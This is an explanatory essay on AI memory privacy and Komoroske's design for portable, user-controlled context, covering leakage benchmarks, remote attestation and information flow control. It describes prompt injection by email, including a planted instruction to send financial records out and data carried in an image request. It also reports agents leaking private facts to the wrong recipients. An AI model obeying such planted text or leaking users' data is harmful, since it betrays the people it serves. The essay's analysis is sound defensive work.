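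GPT-5 had a violation rate of 25 percent and included 57 percent of the facts that its messages needed. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 15 percent, but included only 44 percent of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B had the highest violation rate, 69 percent. These violation rates are worst-case figures, since a fact counts as leaked if it slips into even one of as many as 230 messages. After one attempt at one task, GPT-5's rate was 0.1 percent, and after 40 tasks it was 9.6 percent. Telling GPT-5 to share only the minimum reduced the leaks, but it then left out necessary facts too.

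The labels are open to the criticism that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu make of earlier work. GPT-5 supplied them by playing people with three different attitudes to privacy, and Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the judgments on which all three agreed. Most of their examples are clear, such as a letter to a landlord that mentions the suspension of a nursing license. In a more arguable one, a model gave a human resources office the case number of the user's divorce in a message about benefits, though employers commonly ask for proof of divorce before changing benefits. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the stored facts make sense only alongside others, and that much of the published dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

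Tests from 2026 gave agents access to email, calendars and other applications. Their scores cannot be compared with those of CIMemories, because the tasks differ and the researchers chose situations that tempt a model to say too much. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) found an average leakage rate of 67.9 percent across 15 agents, and they advise reading the rates as a ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 percent of scenarios and included everything it needed to in 81.2 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it needed to in 96.6 percent but leaked in 98.3 percent. Among the tasks that agents attempted, three simple safeguards cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points and the agents' work also improved, which is more encouraging than the trade-off in CIMemories.

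Newer models still leak personal information. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks and found leakage rates from 32.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same model's rate could differ by more than ten percentage points depending on the software around it, so the maker of an assistant can reduce leaks without a better model. On average, the agents leaked credit card details at a rate of 17.1 percent and personal preferences at 84.7 percent. They seem to have learned to treat some types of information as sensitive, the approach Nissenbaum's theory was meant to replace. They are much worse at noticing when a harmless-looking fact is going to the wrong person.

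Users of consumer products also cannot form accurate expectations about data they cannot see. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created fictional users to test ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. On average, the memory that users could view revealed about 20 percent less than the products had stored. All five still disclosed some details after deletion. In a separate demonstration using text written to provoke a leak, Gemini passed stored details to an outside email recipient at a rate of 31.9 percent.

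Training can make models less likely to leak private information. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed the manifesto, highlights a method that rewards models for reasoning about what is appropriate to share. It reduced leaks after training on only 700 invented examples. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes another method, which kept a small model's violation rate on CIMemories below 5 percent after 48 tasks, down from about 26 percent before training. Other training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start to volunteer private memories, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

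Inference is harder to guard against. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for a piece of data also cover what someone can infer from it. She thinks her theory can answer that but finds raw signals such as mouse clicks and GPS coordinates more difficult, because they seem to mean nothing on their own and so escape the norms entirely. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested inference with 288 invented histories in which a sensitive fact emerged only from several conversations together. In one example, a user mentions an appointment date, later a booking code, and later still a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counseling program. A small model told not to volunteer private facts revealed the full secret in 6 to 14 percent of cases, depending on the memory system, while doing an ordinary task that didn't require it. A user who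 reviewed those memories one by one, in the drawer that Komoroske proposes, could reasonably approve them all.

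## How portable, user-controlled context would work, and how far it has come

### More than a right to export

A user who reviews stored memories has only as much control as the provider's settings allow. Komoroske wants to remove the context from the provider's control. In the Techdirt essay he sets three conditions for owning it: nobody else can see the data, no algorithm can analyze it without the user's permission, and the user can move between services "without losing your history." He uses the term Private Intelligence for an AI system that works only for its user, with no conflicting interests.

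He adds that exporting data isn't enough. The user gets a copy, but the company keeps the original and can go on analyzing it. The copy also starts going out of date immediately. If the runner downloads her ChatGPT history in May and moves to Claude, the file contains nothing that she tells Claude in June. If she later goes back to ChatGPT, she has two incomplete histories. Komoroske wants one store that every service uses.

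He also wants users to pay for it. In the Every interview, he argues that a computer works for somebody else if its user doesn't pay for it. In *Bits and Bobs 1/22/25*, Komoroske (2025) imagines an "AI service provider", modeled on the internet service provider, that would sell access to various models along with computing and storage. It would show no ads and be unable to see its customers' data. He suggests it could start at a premium price and lower it over time. Until the price fell, people who couldn't afford it would depend on services like ChatGPT's free plan. OpenAI justifies advertising by pointing to people who can't afford to pay.

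His standard for this company is "Not won't be evil. Can't be evil." A privacy policy cannot meet it, so he turns to hardware.

### Following one request

In *The Context Wars*, Komoroske and colleagues propose separating the models, the user's context, and the interface (the services a person uses) into layers. A "personal context server" would hold the context and supply it to the other two layers. Someone could then use one company's model for reasoning and another's for writing, and both would have access to the same history.

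Supporters of "local-first" software would put this server on the user's own devices. Komoroske shares their ideals but thinks the approach makes a poor consumer product. Copies on a phone and a laptop get out of sync whenever either device is offline, and programmers find it hard to reconcile them afterwards. If the only copy is on the laptop, the phone loses access when the laptop is off.

Komoroske would therefore run the server in a data center using confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a running program's memory encrypted so that even an engineer with physical access to the machine can't read it. In *Confidential computing is a quiet revolution* (Bits and Bobs, 2024), he compares this to an embassy, a piece of sovereign territory inside another country. He says it reduces performance by 1 to 2 percent.

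This shuts out the cloud company that owns the machine. It doesn't shut out whoever wrote the software, who could have programmed it to send everything home. Komoroske separates these two observers in Bits and Bobs' *Both Confidential and Private Compute are about "provably locking observers out"* (2024), and cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a service whose author has locked itself out. Outsiders can check such a claim through remote attestation, which works in three steps:

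1. The author publishes the software's source code. Anyone can read it and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. When the cloud machine starts, its hardware records the hash of what it loaded and signs the record with a key that traces back to the chip's maker.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the two hashes. It sends data only if they match.

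Komoroske expects only technically skilled users to examine the code. Everyone else can rely on their review, because the attestation shows that all users are connecting to the same unmodified program.

Suppose the runner asks for this week's training plan. Her phone carries out the check and opens an encrypted connection to her context server. The server finds her foot injury, her longest recent run and her night shifts, leaves out her antidepressant, and sends the question and the three facts to a model. The answer returns by the same route, and the server stores the plan.

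The cloud company has seen only encrypted data, but the model's provider has received the three facts in readable form. The provider may not know her name if the server sends requests under its own account, but it can still log the text, so the design violates Komoroske's first condition when it uses an ordinary API. The provider does receive only a few facts at a time instead of a whole dossier, but if it could link her requests, it could gradually rebuild part of that dossier.

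Running the model on protected hardware too would close this gap. In *Launch HN*, FrasiertheLion (2025) announced such a service from the start-up Tinfoil, which hosts open models such as Llama and DeepSeek R1. Tinfoil promises that neither it nor the cloud company can see the prompts. Its users would have to give up the strongest closed models.

### What the hardware can promise

Attestation moves the user's trust to the chip's maker. The security firm Distrust points out that the maker controls the secret keys, writes firmware that outsiders can't easily inspect, and can later change how the processor behaves. In 2022 researchers showed that one of Intel's systems had a flaw that could leak the data the system was supposed to protect.

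Supporters of the technology share some of these worries. Unmitigated Risk (2026) praises the messaging service Signal for using protected hardware to hide its users' contacts from its own servers, but reports that the list of known vulnerabilities grows every year and that systems for checking attestations do not work at scale. Komoroske acknowledges that the guarantee isn't absolute.

"Can't be evil" is therefore an overstatement. To read its customers' context, a company would have to defeat the chip's protections or get a malicious program past the people who check the code. That is still much harder than reading conversations stored in readable form in its own database.

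Attestation also proves only which program is running. In remarks reported by the Confidential Computing Consortium, Raghu Yeluri of Intel warns that an agent can run the right code and still go wrong because of what enters its context. He expects attackers to plant manipulations in long-term memory, where they can lie dormant. A personal context server is a long-term memory, and it would take in any email a stranger sent.

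### The iron triangle

Komoroske describes the underlying problem as an "iron triangle" of untrusted code, sensitive data and network access. He argues that a safe system can have only two of the three. A program with all three could find someone's bank login and send it to a thief. Code is untrusted if the user hasn't chosen to trust it, either directly or through an intermediary such as an app store.

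| System | Untrusted code | Sensitive data | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Yes | Only what the user enters | Yes |
| App from a store | No, the store reviews it | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer's code inside the user's own store of data | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI agent that reads email and uses the web | Yes, in effect | Yes | Yes |

The third row comes from an example in his December 2025 notes. He imagines the furniture retailer Pottery Barn offering AI recommendations but first asking for a customer's private Pinterest boards, a photograph of her living room and her salary. Nobody would agree to that before seeing a result. If the retailer's code ran on the customer's side, cut off from the network, the retailer would receive none of her data. She could see the recommendations, then remove her salary to check whether including it had improved them.

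Traditional desktop programs often had all three, so people have sometimes accepted the risk that the triangle describes. When his interviewer raised the example of Windows, Komoroske agreed that a large software market had grown up on it anyway, and said that installing programs there was more dangerous.

Prompt injection makes the risk harder to accept, because an agent can end up in the last row even when every program it runs comes from a reputable company. In this attack, the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. Komoroske says that language models make all text "effectively executable". He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands in SQL, a database language, into a form on a website. Programmers can stop SQL injection by marking whatever a visitor types as data, because SQL has a strict grammar. No equivalent marking reliably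 stops a model from following instructions written in ordinary English.

A spam email could thus contain instructions for the runner's assistant to send her financial records to an outside address. The assistant could also leak her data by loading a picture of a cat from the attacker's site, because the request for the picture can carry the data. Komoroske doesn't expect better models to solve this. He thinks even an agent that was right 99.999 percent of the time would be unacceptable if its rare mistakes included $5,000 purchases. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* similarly advises designers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything its user could ask it to do.

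### Rules that travel with the data

Komoroske's proposed solution, contextual flow control, is to track where data goes so that untrusted code can work on it but can't send it anywhere it shouldn't. In the July 2025 interview he declined to explain it in depth because it was "still very fuzzy", but he had already outlined it in Bits and Bobs' *New laws of physics for software* (2024). The approach combines Nissenbaum's contextual integrity with information flow control, a roughly 50-year-old mathematical framework for proving what a program can reveal.

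Developers would divide software into sealed modules so that the system could see everything passing between them. Before running a program, the system would check every possible path against the user's rules and reject the program if any path broke one. Komoroske likens this to "type checking for privacy policies". Many programming languages use type checking to reject mistakes such as multiplying a name by a number. A language model could read the error and rewrite a rejected program until it passed.

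Komoroske (2026), in *Bits and Bobs 2/2/26*, adds that the rules should be "viral". When two pieces of data combine, the result takes on the stricter rule. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may receive a piece of data *x*. If a draft message uses both the runner's calendar and her medical record, then

*R*(draft) = *R*(calendar) ∩ *R*(medical record).

Her manager and her doctor may see the calendar, but only her doctor may see the medical record. A message that draws on both can go only to her doctor, so the system blocks it from going to her manager, however the model words it. A draft based on the calendar alone would go through. Unlike the tests of agents' discretion, this protection doesn't require the model to judge what is appropriate.

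*GIF* (2026), a paper from the Columbia University research group DAPLab, explains that any word of a language model's input can influence any word of its output. Simple labels therefore spread until they cover nearly everything, a problem known as "taint explosion". Once the assistant has read the medical record, even a harmless request to swap Tuesday's shift becomes restricted. DAPLab is trying to measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Splitting the work into many small model calls, each with its own context, would also help, and Komoroske expects agents to develop that way for other reasons.

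Labels can also be too lenient. Yang and colleagues' invented histories contained secrets that emerged only when a model combined several innocuous remarks. Each remark would carry a permissive rule, so applying the strictest of those rules would still not protect the secret. Someone also has to write the rules. In the dinner-party example, Komoroske's scheme could protect the friend by attaching her wish for confidentiality to her email, but only if she or the runner had thought to record it.

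Parts of the idea have nevertheless been built. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, develops a formal model of what such tracking can guarantee and examines how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. In May 2026, Microsoft announced a version called FIDES, for developers who use its Agent Framework, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*. FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and automatically carries the labels along as the agent uses its tools. A "private" label does not by itself distinguish the runner's doctor from her manager, so FIDES falls short of contextual integrity, but it directly addresses the attack by email.

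Komoroske thinks the method was impractical until recently because developers would have had to rewrite their software to fit it, which now takes little work with AI. He also predicts that aggregators will have no interest in it, since they want to keep data in their own systems. Microsoft's release suggests that a large company will adopt the security method when its customers need it, but not that it will let users take their data elsewhere.

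### Whether people want it

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, has promoted a similar separation of data from apps since the 2010s through a project called Solid, which gives people personal data stores. It has not found a mass audience. Few people want an empty data store with few apps, and the lack of users discourages developers from writing more.

Komoroske agrees that privacy alone won't attract most people. Of two alternatives to Twitter, he considers Mastodon pure in its principles but finicky to use, and Bluesky an ordinary consumer product whose clever design is apparent only to those who look closely. Most people would judge his system's security by asking a friend who knows more about it. In *Bits and Bobs 3/17/26*, Komoroske (2026) proposes a test based on DuckDuckGo, a search engine whose users, he says, care enough about privacy to accept an inferior product. If a new product's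 first customers are mostly people like them, it has probably found only a tiny market.

Komoroske expects people to adopt an AI system for what it can do once it has all their data. He saw evidence for this in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users could connect to their files and accounts and let act for them. According to Willison (2026), its first code appeared on 25 November 2025, and by mid-February it had 196,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. In his February notes, Komoroske called it the most interesting thing in AI since ChatGPT and also "catastrophically insecure". Some users ran it inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off simulated computer, but he thought this missed the point because they then put all their sensitive data in there too.

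OpenClaw shows strong demand, at least among technical people, for AI that works across all of a person's data. Many of these people will accept its dangers, which weakens the commercial case for a safer, slower alternative. Komoroske answers that they are tinkerers, and that a secure "fabric" connecting everyone's data would bring the same power to the rest of the public.

The fabric would at first draw data from existing services and send the results back to them. Komoroske thinks people would gradually keep more of their data in the fabric and need the old services less. Those services may not cooperate. In March he reported that Amazon had won a court order blocking the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent, even though customers had given the agent permission to use their accounts. "The Silo Wars have begun!" he wrote. In the same notes he argued that people should own, and never rent,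 the "system of record" of their lives, the authoritative version of their information. If a court lets a company block an agent that its customer has authorized, the customer's consent isn't enough to get their data into that record.

Moving the data may not make it useful either. Zep, which sells memory software to developers and so has an interest in the matter, argues that memory built for one product may be worthless in another. This depends on the form of the memory. Any good model can use the sentence "she broke a bone in her foot in the spring", but a fitness app's private injury-risk score of 0.7 is of little use to a service that doesn't know how the app calculates it.

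### What exists by late 2026

Common Tools has published pieces of the system. In November 2025 it released the code for a proof of concept of remote attestation. Playbooks, a directory of instructions for AI coding tools, lists several from the company's public code repository. They help developers build and test small programs, link them to data and deploy them. All of this is for developers, and the runner couldn't move her context into any of it.

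She could use Anthropic's import tool for Claude. She pastes a prompt from Anthropic into her old chatbot, which prints what it has stored about her, and she pastes the result into Claude. This takes minutes and saves her from starting over, so it makes leaving easier. But by Komoroske's standard it is only copying. The old provider keeps its data, Anthropic gains a readable copy, and the two profiles diverge from then on. OpenAI and Google let users download their chat histories, which is also copying.

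The Human Context Protocol, a proposal from researchers, comes closer to what he wants. People would keep their preferences in a store they controlled, and AI systems would request only the parts they needed. If providers adopted it, this would satisfy his conditions about permission and movement, but not the condition that nobody else can see the data, since a provider can read whatever the store releases to it.

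Under Article 20 of the EU's GDPR, chatbot users can obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format, and can have it sent directly to another company where this is technically feasible. The right applies when the company relies on consent or a contract to process the data. Under EU regulators' guidance, it covers data that a company observes as someone uses its service, but not what the company infers. The runner's messages would qualify, while a chatbot's guess about her mood might not. She could request that guess under the separate right of access, which is broader but doesn't require a format that another service can use. Neither right obliges a new provider to accept the data or make it work in its own service.

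The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring continuous, real-time portability, which would keep a second copy up to date. This requirement applies only to the large platform services that the European Commission has designated, and the platform may still keep and read its own copy.
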